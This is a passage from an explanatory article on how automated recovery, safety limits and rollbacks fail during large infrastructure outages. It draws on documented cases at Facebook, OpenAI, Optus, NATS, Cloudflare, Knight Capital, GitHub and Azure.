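They call harmful recovery common but do not compare it with how often recovery works. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, write in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. If so, doing nothing is a poor rule for everyday faults, though a good one for large, unusual failures.

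### Metastable failures

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave researchers a common name and framework for self-sustaining outages. Marc Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) extended the framework using 22 cases. A metastable failure starts when a trigger overloads the system by raising demand or cutting capacity. Amplification then makes the overload worse, often through retries, where a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again. If the amplified overload continues after the trigger has gone, the loop that maintains it is called a sustaining effect. At Facebook, the trigger was the invalid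 setting, and the extra queries after each error both amplified and sustained the overload.

A system can run for years in a vulnerable state, where the right trigger would start such a loop. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, it can support 3,000 a second. If the cache empties at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers arrive too late to refill the cache, and the overload continues.

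They also derive a load below which no trigger can cause a lasting failure:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ (largest growth in load × largest loss of capacity)

Both terms in the brackets are factors, so a system whose capacity can fall by half has a capacity factor of 2. If programs may retry each request twice, one request can become three, and the safe load is a third of capacity even if capacity never falls. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. Staying below the safe load is expensive, and Charapko argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that avoiding the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible.

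The model above keeps capacity fixed, but overload often slows a server down. With r = 1 and a capacity of 100, the server always recovers, because it clears 40 more queries each round than users add. If the overload cuts capacity to 50, the load rises by 10 queries every round.

Something like this happened during a load test at Twitter, which Huang and colleagues describe from internal data. A longer queue of jobs took up more memory, so the servers spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of memory that programs no longer need. That slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut the load in steps to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the queue was still over 50% longer than before the peak, and the share of successful requests was still falling. The service met its target again only after operators restarted it.

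### Getting out of the loop

Engineers usually start by fixing the trigger, which they take to be the root cause. Once the loop sustains itself, they also have to reduce the load or raise the load at which the system can recover. Returning to normal load may not be enough, as the Twitter case shows. Huang and colleagues note that engineers who do not understand the loop cannot tell how much load to shed, so the outage lasts longer and they resort to drastic steps such as restarting servers. A restart helps partly because it empties the queues. AWS's engineers both reduced the load and restarted servers to restore lease renewals in October 2025.

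The size of a queue can decide whether a system recovers on its own. Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second. Programs normally sent it 5 a second, waited 5 seconds for each answer and retried up to five times. The researchers raised the rate to 15 a second for ten minutes, then lowered it to 5 again. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck half an hour later. A request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, so the program that sent it has given up before the server answers. The wait in a full queue of 35 is only 3.5 seconds, which probably explains the difference.

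Throttling limits how fast requests arrive. One common form is exponential backoff, where a program waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. AWS's storage machines did not back off enough in 2011, and AWS promised to correct this. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes hours of a Google Cloud outage in June 2025 to programs that restarted together and flooded their databases without backing off, though its account is second-hand.

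Adding servers may not raise capacity fast enough. If a cache that answers 99% of requests fails, the database behind it suddenly gets 100 times its usual load, and few autoscalers could keep up.

Engineers who misunderstand a loop can also make the next outage worse. During an outage of AWS's SimpleDB database in June 2014, storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries, then gave up and stopped serving data. Engineers blamed the outage on the servers giving up and decided that they should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues warn that unlimited retries strengthen such a loop, and they describe a similar outage about a year later at DynamoDB, where storage servers also kept retrying. After a retry loop in 2013, engineers at the music service Spotify began recording more detail about each failed request, which added work to every retry in the next outage.

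### Changing the order of repairs

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that shedding load, which means refusing users, often treats the symptom. In their simulation of a retry loop, the server wastes much of its time on retries of requests it has already answered. If it puts new requests and retries in separate queues and serves the new ones first, it can recover without refusing any users.

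In their theory, the underlying fault is a cycle of parts in which each part's corrective action disturbs the next. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a system without such a cycle cannot have a metastable failure. The cycle can occur without retries or a growing queue. In an example they cite, an air-conditioning failure caused a server to overheat, and a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which overheated it again.

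The main case comes from a large gaming platform. A cluster manager program kept a minimum number of servers active, and each server had to send it regular messages. If the messages stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke a spare. After several servers crashed, the others became too busy to send their messages on time, so the manager put them to sleep too. This took effect immediately, but the spares took longer to wake. In the meantime even fewer servers shared the work, and more of them failed to send their messages on time. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

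Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager to wake the spare first and put the silent server to sleep only after a delay. The delay must exceed the time a spare takes to wake plus the time between checks for messages. Otherwise, one server could go to sleep while another's replacement was still starting. If there is no spare, the silent server stays on until one appears or its messages resume. The manager does not need to determine why a server is silent, which partly addresses the difficulty Guo and colleagues raised. The researchers proved that the design recovers once the crashes stop, but they assumed that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, which Twitter's backlog shows is not always true.

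Amazon's storage machines already followed a similar order in 2011, keeping each old copy until a new one existed. This protected the data, but when space ran out, the machines got stuck looking for more even though the old copies were intact and reachable again. After the outage, AWS decided that in a large interruption the machines should focus on reconnecting to their old copies.

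## How do engineers lose access to the systems they must repair?

Engineers have to reach a server before they can reduce its load or restart it. On 4 October 2021, circular dependencies stopped Facebook's engineers from reaching servers remotely, and the company's services were down for more than six hours.

### Facebook's backbone

A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres to each other and to smaller facilities that pass users' requests in from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), a maintenance command meant to check the backbone's available capacity instead cut all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. Facebook would not tell Communications of the ACM more about the tool than it had already published, so outsiders do not know what the command or the bug was.

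The smaller facilities also house Facebook's DNS servers. Other networks find these servers through BGP, a protocol for advertising which addresses each network can reach. Facebook had programmed its DNS servers to withdraw their advertisements if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because the others can take over. With the backbone gone, every facility lost contact at once and withdrew its advertisements. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet had no route to them.

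The engineers could not reach the data centres the normal way because the backbone was down, and many of their tools for investigating outages needed DNS. Facebook's out-of-band access, which is meant to reach machines without using the network under repair, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why.

Engineers therefore had to go to the data centres in person. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to get in and start work. *Locked out and totally down* (Heath, 2021) reports that other staff could email each other but not outsiders, and could not sign in to Zoom or Google Docs because that required their work accounts. Those who had signed in to Google Docs before the outage could still use it.

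Press reports also claimed engineers had used an angle grinder to reach the servers. Heath's article for The Verge added this as confirmed at 9:06 p.m. and removed it 19 minutes later, after the reporter withdrew the confirmation. The next day Bakker (2021), in *Disaster Recovery Process*, quoted a correction on a mailing list for network operators: physical security had held up the team, but had not required a saw or grinder. Heath also cites a New York Times report that some employees' badges had stopped opening doors. Facebook's account mentions only deliberate security measures, so it is unclear whether the badges delayed the repair team.

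Once the backbone was working, engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed the caches.

Automation spread this outage but did not start it. Even if the DNS servers had kept advertising themselves, engineers would have had no network path to the data centres, though some of their tools might have worked. Facebook argued that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a backup network that fails along with the main one.

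### OpenAI's control plane

OpenAI's engineers lost access on 11 December 2024 because a control plane was too overloaded to accept their commands. The company was installing a program on all of its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters to collect detailed measurements of their control planes. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the program's configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane. Each request also used more resources in larger clusters.

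If n machines each send a request that takes work proportional to n, the total load is proportional to n², so a cluster 20 times the size of a test cluster would put 400 times the load on its control plane. OpenAI had tried the program on a test cluster the day before and found no problems. Before the rollout, engineers also checked how much memory and processing power it would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

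DNS caches hid the problem at first. Programs in a cluster used DNS to find each other, and DNS needed the control plane, but each machine kept copies of recent answers. These copies expired over about 20 minutes, so services kept working while the rollout continued. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, as customers began to notice, but the rollout still reached the last clusters at 3:20.

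The engineers knew they had to remove the new program, but they could do this only through the overloaded control plane. They tried three ways around it at the same time:

- They made the clusters smaller, so that fewer machines sent requests. If the load grows with the square of the cluster's size, halving a cluster cuts the load to a quarter.
- They blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface. This stopped new expensive requests and gave the servers time to recover.
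- They added capacity to the control plane so it could work through the waiting requests and accept the command to remove the program.

Engineers can generally do all three from outside Kubernetes by working directly with the machines and network it runs on. OpenAI credits the combination, so we can't tell which helped most. The first cluster recovered at 4:36. The last recovered at 7:38, more than four hours after engineers had found the cause. Some clusters needed extra manual work because many services tried to download resources at once.

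An automated program caused this lockout, although it only took measurements and repaired nothing. OpenAI had no emergency route into an overloaded control plane and promised to build this form of break-glass access. It also planned to make its services less dependent on the control plane, which would keep ChatGPT running during a similar failure. Engineers would still need another way to remove the faulty program.

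### Too many routes at Optus and Rogers

Optus, an Australian phone company, lost its national network at 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023 when about 90 of its routers disconnected themselves from the rest of the network. They had been receiving routing information, which tells a router where to send traffic, from an exchange run by Optus's parent company, Singtel. During a planned upgrade, much more of this information than usual arrived through a different Singtel router. It exceeded a preset safety limit on the Optus routers, which caused them to disconnect.

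Optus at first emphasised the upgrade, but Singtel objected that it was not the root cause. In a later submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, Optus agreed and said the routers' limits were default settings from Cisco, the manufacturer. Cisco replied that the routers had performed as configured. These statements are consistent, because the upgrade was the trigger and the limits turned it into an outage. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, Optus's chief executive testified that the company's team had not known about the failsafe.

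Without that knowledge, the engineers spent about six hours investigating six possible causes, including an attack. They also rolled back Optus's overnight changes, which made no difference. At 10:21 a.m. they found that resetting the routing connections restored services. They then had to restart around 100 devices at 14 sites, some by hand. Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m.

The safety feature that automatically disconnected the routers caused the outage. It also locked engineers out, because a disconnected router cannot receive the commands they would ordinarily send over the network to switch it back on. The Australian Government (2024) later agreed that phone companies should be required to have remote access to their management tools when the core of their network fails. Optus was already arranging this access.

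A different automatic disconnection might have helped people reach emergency services. When a phone tower loses its connection to the core network, it can shut down so that nearby phones switch to another company's network. Optus's 4G and 5G towers did this, but some 3G equipment stayed on even though it could not carry calls. Optus suggested that phones stayed connected to this equipment and so never looked for another network, and expert advice to a government review supported this explanation. ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) reports that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number. The government decided to explicitly require these tower shutdowns.

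On 8 July 2022, the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers was working on the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. A configuration error flooded the core routers with data and crashed them, according to BIV's report on a review for the Canadian regulator. That review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), reports that the outage lasted 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers.

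Rogers engineers controlled the company's equipment through a management network that ran over the same core network, so when the core crashed, they lost the access they needed to repair it. Automation was incidental to this lockout, because a person made the mistake and any crash of the core would have locked the engineers out.

Rogers' later fixes included safeguards against such floods and changes to the management network, according to Cartt.ca. But a safeguard can also take down a network if every router disconnects at its limit, as the Optus outage showed. A router could instead refuse the extra routes and stay connected, much as Guo and colleagues recommend for overloaded servers. Some traffic might not arrive, but engineers would have a better chance of reaching the router.

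### AT&T's protect mode

AT&T's outage of 22 February 2024 also began with a protective reaction, but lost access was not the main reason it lasted so long. At 2:42 a.m. the company added misconfigured equipment to its mobile network. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found that this put the network into "protect mode", which was supposed to keep the error from affecting other services. Protect mode disconnected every device, and the nationwide outage began three minutes after the change.

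Engineers took almost two hours to reverse the change. Phones then had to register with the network again, and so many tried at once that they overwhelmed the registration systems. Full recovery took at least 12 hours. As in the self-sustaining outages, reversing the change didn't restore service by itself. But this rush came from a single mass disconnection, and there is no sign that it would have continued indefinitely.

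In this case, automation spread a local mistake to the whole country. According to Converge Digest, equipment further along the network had no controls to contain the error. AT&T added such controls within 48 hours and later increased the capacity of its registration systems. The added capacity matters because protect mode may be the right response to some future error, and the network will then need to re-register everyone.

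### A flight plan that kept coming back

During the UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023, engineers had poor access to the system they needed to fix, and automation undid repairs. NATS, which runs the service, processes airlines' flight plans with a program that has a backup copy on separate equipment. At 8:32 a.m. both copies stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving the plan for a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

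The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned, reconstructs the error. To find the UK part of a route, the program looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It chose Deauville in France as the exit point because Deauville's code, DVL, appeared in the airline's original plan, where it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft would pass Devil's Lake long before it reached the UK, so in the program's data the flight left UK airspace before entering it. The program went into maintenance mode to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and also went into maintenance mode.

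Computer Weekly described the flight plan as incorrectly formatted, but the review found that it fully complied with international rules.

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a busy hour, so NATS had to restrict flights. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

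Engineers tried to restart the program, but the faulty plan was still in its message queue. The messaging system removed a message only after the program confirmed processing it. Each time the program reconnected to that system, it received the same plan and returned to maintenance mode before confirming anything. Engineers had paused new messages, but this one was already in a queue that the pause did not affect.

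A specialist on call at home tried to fix the problem remotely, but a full restart required someone on site. At 10:12 a.m. the specialist and the manager on duty agreed that the specialist should travel in, and the specialist arrived at 11:47. The system's design then made it hard to verify the specialist's password. Restarting the hardware did not help because the plan was still waiting to be processed. NATS brought in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure began. Its engineers gave instructions for isolating the message at 12:58 p.m., and automatic processing resumed at 2:27.

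Automation therefore caused this lockout. Every restart failed because the queue redelivered the message, so better remote access would have saved the engineers a journey but not fixed the problem. They needed to know how the two systems interacted, and Frequentis Comsoft argued that NATS's staff could not reasonably have worked that out alone.

The queue was designed to keep messages because later ones might update earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt the rest. The program stopped because it could not tell whether one plan was bad or many were. The weak point was the handover to the backup, which NATS and the manufacturer had meant mainly for hardware failures. The manufacturer conceded that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the main copy.

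Later tests weakened the argument that stopping was necessary. In June 2024 NATS found that the 2018 version of the program would have set this flight plan aside for manual processing and continued with the rest. That version checked for nonsensical results, which NATS had not known. The check was missing after the manufacturer largely rewrote the software in 2021.

### Customers shut out of Cloudflare

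Customers can be locked out too. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites, whose owners control their settings through an online dashboard. During an outage, an owner might want to use the dashboard to route visitors around Cloudflare, but in the outage of 18 November 2025, most owners who tried to log in could not.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) attributes the outage to a change in database permissions that put duplicate entries in a file used to identify bots. The software on Cloudflare's machines accepted up to 200 entries and crashed when a larger file arrived. An automated system made a new file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network. The permissions change had reached only part of the database, so some files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack,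 especially because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, had coincidentally gone down too.

The dashboard was mostly working, but new logins failed because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, which had gone down. Customers who were already logged in could keep using the dashboard, as at Facebook. Logins began to work again at 13:10 UTC, after engineers routed another affected service around the failed software. At 14:30 they installed a good file everywhere, but ten minutes later a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard and shut many customers out again until about 15:30.

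Automation spread the bad file, but the login failure didn't depend on automation, since anything that disabled Turnstile would have kept customers out. Cloudflare's engineers still had enough control to bypass parts of the network and replace the file. The lockout affected customers, who could otherwise have moved their sites elsewhere.

### Listing what each repair tool needs

Any organisation can look for these traps by listing everything each of its repair tools depends on, then considering what would happen if each item failed. The list has to include indirect dependencies. Cloudflare's dashboard depended on a login page, which depended on Turnstile, which depended on the network that had failed, so a list that stopped at the login page would have missed the problem.

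More formally, for every component c, there should be at least one tool that can repair c and does not need c, directly or indirectly. This table applies the test to an invented company:

| Way in | What it needs | Network fails | Sign-in fails | Control plane overloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management dashboard | Network, sign-in, control plane | No | No | No |
| Remote command line | Network, sign-in | No | No | Yes |
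| Visit to the data centre, using a local password | Badge reader, which needs the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate phone line, using a stored key | The phone company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the phone line, the company would have no way in when its network failed. Keeping a metal key to the data centre would be an inexpensive way to add one. Each "yes" must also mean that the engineer can make the repair as well as connect. Engineers at NATS could restart the program many times but could not move the message that kept stopping it.

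The test would probably have exposed the problems at Rogers and Cloudflare, where the dependency was a permanent part of the design. It could have exposed OpenAI's too, but only if the list included the fact that removing a program requires a control plane with spare capacity. It would have helped AT&T little, because recovery there depended mainly on how fast phones could register again. At Optus, it might have shown that engineers needed another way to reach the routers, but it would not have revealed a safety limit that nobody on the team knew about.

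Keeping the list of repair tools current is hard. NATS's investigation concluded that its systems were so complex, and changed so often, that maintaining an up-to-date map of them was "effectively impossible". The review panel thought NATS should treat this as a major finding. A list of repair tools is much shorter than a map of all the systems, but it still goes out of date when someone adds a new check to a login page.

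Organisations need to test their repair tools with the dependencies switched off. Facebook had run drills that took whole regions offline, and it credited them for the smooth restart in 2021, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. OpenAI planned to test whether its services could run without the control plane. An engineer can run a smaller test by disconnecting a laptop from the company network, signing out of everything and trying to reach a machine that needs repair. Saved copies or logins could let this test succeed at first, just as caches hid OpenAI's problem for 20 minutes, so the test should continue until they have all expired.

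## Why do rollbacks fail?

Once engineers can reach a broken system, they usually try a rollback first, because it can end an outage before anyone understands the fault. Google's four-minute outage ended that way. But a rollback can fail if the change that caused the outage, or the work people have done since, has damaged something the rollback needs.

### A broken rollback tool

Azure Active Directory checks sign-ins for Microsoft's services and for many other companies' applications. Microsoft normally releases updates to it in five stages over several days, starting with a test stage that has no customer data. On 28 September 2020, an update meant only for the test stage went to all five at once and crashed the service's programs as they started. In the Americas, only 17% of sign-in attempts succeeded.

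An automated rollback failed during a Microsoft 365 login outage in 2020 because a bug in the release system had corrupted the deployment metadata, the records of which version belongs where. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login issues* (2020) reproduces Microsoft's account. Engineers started the rollback at 22:02 UTC, 37 minutes after the outage began. After it failed, they bypassed the release system and changed the service's configuration by hand, starting at 22:47 and finishing at 23:59. Most customers could sign in normally by 00:23.

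One bug disabled both staged release and rollback, which had looked like separate protections. The manual route worked because it did not use the release system. OpenAI's engineers had no such route in December 2024. To remove the faulty program, they needed the control plane that the program had overloaded.

Microsoft fixed the bug, added a way to restore an earlier copy of the metadata and expanded its rollback drills. It also promised to speed up work on a backup sign-in system. Turscak explains that this system did not help in the March 2021 outage because it could issue tokens, but checking them still depended on the faulty public list of keys.

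### A dangerous old version

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, made a software failure worse by removing new code from its servers. That day's trades cost it more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

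Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

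In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code handled an order. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached this server activated Power Peg, which sent small orders without stopping.

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. It rolled back the code, but customers' orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too, as it had on the eighth. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The SEC's order does not give the time of the rollback, so it cannot be used to work out how much of the loss the rollback caused.

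Rollbacks are attractive because operators can do them without diagnosing the fault, but Knight needed a diagnosis. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody used them to find the problem. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that.

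### A bad version saved as good

Azure Front Door carries web traffic for Microsoft and its customers through more than 200 sites worldwide. New configurations roll out in stages, with health checks at each stage. When a configuration passes every check, the system saves it as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback.

On 29 October 2025 a faulty configuration passed every check. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that the servers crashed only later, when they cleared old configurations from memory. By then the faulty configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the last known good version, so an automatic rollback would have restored the fault.

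According to InfoQ (2025), Microsoft blocked further changes at 17:30 UTC and began deploying a working configuration ten minutes later, but the outage lasted until 00:05. Much of the delay came from restarting the servers. Local copies of processed configurations would have let them restart in about an hour, but a bug discarded those copies. The servers therefore had to process hundreds of thousands of customers' configurations again, which took about four and a half hours. The Stack reports that Microsoft also brought traffic back in phases to avoid another overload.

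Waiting longer before saving a version as good would catch more slow faults, but no waiting period catches them all. Keeping several older versions protects better, and Microsoft has since made it possible to return to any of them with one click. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had a similar problem with its release tool. *Improve scap/deploy rollback turnaround times* describes attempts to revert that led back to the latest bad version. Rollbacks also failed to finish because too many copies of the old software were unhealthy.

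### Data that has moved on

GitHub's October 2018 database failover became unsafe to reverse before anyone could have stepped in. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), applications began writing to the West Coast databases as soon as a 43-second disconnection ended, and the first alarms went off only afterward.

Without the failover, the disconnection would probably have caused about a minute of errors. The failover software worked as configured, but applications on the East Coast could not run properly while sending most of their database requests across the country. Many users found the site unusable.

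Engineers decided to keep the West Coast data and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, then copy the newer data into them. The backups held several terabytes and were in remote storage, so restoring them took hours. All the main databases were back on the East Coast by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of copies used for reading were still hours behind. As people in Europe and the United States started work, those copies fell further behind, until engineers added more copies to share the load.

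GitHub had also paused some jobs to protect the data, leaving more than five million notifications to other services and 80,000 website builds in a queue. About 200,000 notifications expired and were lost before engineers extended the time limit. The site returned to normal after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

Engineers still had to deal with the writes that had never been copied from the East Coast. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 of them. If these came from ten seconds of normal use, the 40 minutes of West Coast data would contain about 229,000 writes for that group alone. Keeping the West Coast data therefore left far fewer writes to sort out. Some users had already redone their missing changes, and engineers planned to merge others automatically or contact the users. GitHub wrote that no user data was lost, but it published the report before this work was finished.

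Afterwards, GitHub decided to stop its software from moving main databases between regions. If the East Coast data centre is really lost, a person will have to approve the move, so the outage will last longer.

### Nothing left to go back to

In May 2024 Google Cloud automatically deleted a private cloud (a group of virtual machines reserved for one customer) that belonged to the Australian pension fund UniSuper. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff left a setting blank while creating the private cloud. The software gave the private cloud a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended. Google warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but nobody had requested this one, so UniSuper got no warning.

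Staff from both organisations worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the private cloud, its network and security settings, and its applications. Then they recovered the data from backups.

Accounts differ on which backups saved UniSuper's data. UniSuper (2024), in a joint statement with Google, said that the deletion covered two geographic areas and credited backups held with another provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) concluded that without those backups the fund would have lost everything it stored with Google. Google later said that the private cloud was in two zones of a single region, and that backups in its own storage service in that region survived and were essential to the recovery, along with other companies' backup software. UniSuper's page now refers readers to this more detailed account, though Google had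 an interest in showing that its storage had worked.

On either account, a second running copy did not help, because the deletion removed it too. Keeping copies far apart protects against a fire or a power cut, but to protect against a mistaken deletion, no single command should be able to remove both the system and its backup. A soft delete, which hides data for a period before erasing it, also gives people time to object. Google Cloud lists soft deletes among its safeguards but does not explain why this private cloud could not be recovered that way.

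### Reversing and compensating

Reversing an action restores a system's previous state, while compensating for it means making further changes to repair its effects. If a shop accidentally lowers a price from £50 to £5, restoring the old price reverses the change but doesn't undo purchases already made at £5. The shop can cancel those orders, ask for more money or accept the loss, but each option is a new action that affects people who relied on the lower price.

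Engineers can often reverse a mistake without undoing later work, unless that work builds on the mistake. Restoring an old copy of everything then also erases work that people want to keep, which at GitHub would have been 40 minutes of users' changes. Knight could not reverse its trades on its own because other firms held the other side of them, so even a perfect rollback of its software would have left it with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

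An outage at Cloudflare on 20 February 2026 needed both kinds of repair. Some customers have Cloudflare advertise their own internet addresses through BGP, and a new cleanup program was supposed to remove addresses that customers no longer wanted advertised. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the program requested a list of pending deletions but left a value blank. The software that received the request treated it as one for all customers' addresses, and the cleanup program began deleting them.

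An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes. That ended the deletions, but about 1,100 blocks of addresses were already unreachable. Some customers restored theirs through Cloudflare's dashboard, and a software release brought the total restored to about 800. The other 300 or so had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to restore those settings on every machine in the network, which took until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the program stopped.

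Cloudflare could not roll back quickly because it kept customers' choices and the live network's settings in the same database. It decided to take snapshots of the live settings so that engineers could revert the settings for one customer or for all of them. The cleanup program was part of an effort to make changes safer by replacing manual work with automation.

Work that started before a rollback can also continue after it. Remote.It, a remote-access company, immediately rolled back a bad update in July 2026, but requests that had already started kept overloading its database. Remote.It's *Incidet summary of 7/8/2026 outage* (2026) reports that engineers had to shut off one route into the service while they cleared the slow requests. GitHub (2026) describes another July outage in which recovery took several hours because engineers had to correct overwritten settings and check them on many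 machines.

### Safety checks that block the repair

Checks meant to stop bad releases can also block the fix. Flagsmith, which makes software for switching features on and off, had alarms that cancelled a release when errors rose. *When Canary Alerts Go Wrong* explains that the alarms counted errors across all traffic without separating them by version. They kept firing after a rollback, and the release tool would not install the fix while they were on. Engineers spent about three hours on manual repairs across eight regions.

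Wellcome Collection, a London museum and library, had a smaller version of this problem when parts of its website failed on 20 October 2025. According to its *Incident retro* (2025), a staff member tried to publish a notice about the outage by changing the site's code. The automatic tests would have blocked the notice because they needed content from Prismic, the outside service that the broken pages also used.

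Bypassing the checks is also risky. Azure Front Door's protections stopped a faulty configuration on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the service's larger outage. Engineers then bypassed those protections during a manual cleanup, and the configuration spread and disrupted traffic, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since required cleanups to go through the same stages as other changes.

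Microsoft also advises its customers to put an urgent fix through the usual stages, but much faster. Even then, the stages can considerably delay recovery for customers. In the gateway outage of September 2026, Microsoft had identified the change to reverse by 23:55 UTC. The rollback began in one region at 1:15 and reached the others by 2:15, after engineers had checked the result. That caution was reasonable because the software had already failed in an unexpected way.

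After the outage of 29 October 2025, Microsoft blocked changes to Azure Front Door until 5 November while it added safeguards. The block would also have stopped customers from correcting their own settings. When changes resumed, they took about 45 minutes to spread, compared with 5 to 10 before, and even urgent corrections were delayed. Microsoft had cut that time to about 20 minutes by March 2026.

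### What a rollback needs

A rollback is likely to work if it meets these conditions:

- The rollback tool and its records still work when the new version is broken.
- Engineers have kept several earlier versions, including some that ran long enough for slow faults to appear.
- The old version can handle the data, settings and requests that exist now.
- The old version can start quickly and carry the full load.
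- People have not yet built on the new state, or engineers have a way to keep their work.
- The checks on a release can tell the repair's errors from those of the version it replaces.

Engineers can often keep old and new versions compatible by making a change in two steps. They first release software that can read both the old and new forms of the data, and start writing the new form only once that software is running everywhere. If the second step goes wrong, they can reverse it and still read everything. Knight could have given its new code its own flag, so that the new orders would not have activated Power Peg.

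Software can also avoid the need for a rollback by rejecting a bad change and continuing to use the previous version. Cloudflare adopted this approach after its November 2025 outage, so its software should no longer crash when it cannot read a file. However, a readable file with the wrong contents would still get through unless health checks caught its effects.

### Testing with bad changes

The most direct test of a rollback is to release a bad change on purpose. Microsoft has done this regularly with Azure Front Door since late 2025. Each server now has a spare process, called the Food Taster, that loads new configurations before the processes that handle customers' traffic do. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill in January 2026 in which engineers gave the Food Taster deliberately faulty configurations. The Food Taster crashed as expected, the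 system halted the update within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing.

The configuration that caused the October outage did its damage after the checks had finished, so drills need faults that appear late as well as immediate crashes, which are the easiest to catch. Microsoft tried to remove this delay by making servers finish all their processing before they approve a configuration, but that does not catch faults that unusual traffic triggers hours later.

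Drills should also cover the whole repair. Before its 2018 outage, GitHub tested restoring its backups every day, but it had never had to rebuild an entire group of databases from them. A team that always rolls back within a minute of release learns little about whether the old version can read an hour of data written by the new one. Slack, a workplace messaging company, has useful targets for timing: detect and fix a bad release within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes by hand, and catch it before it reaches 10% of servers.

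Tests can cause losses too. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for not asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, as its order router did ten months later.

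## How often must people take over, and how well do they manage?

People had to step in to resolve 75% of the incidents in Courtney Nash's 2024 study of automation. Nash searched the VOID's collection of more than 10,000 incident reports for terms such as "self-heal", "load balancer" and "retry storm". The search returned 459 candidates, of which 189 stayed in the final set.

A lockout would fall into the study's category for automation that hindered the repair. Nash's talk gives no figure for that category, and the 75% is not a rate of lockouts. The VOID (2024) lists ways automation made incidents worse, including retry storms, unexpected interactions between components and interference with access to logs, which are programs' records of their own activity.

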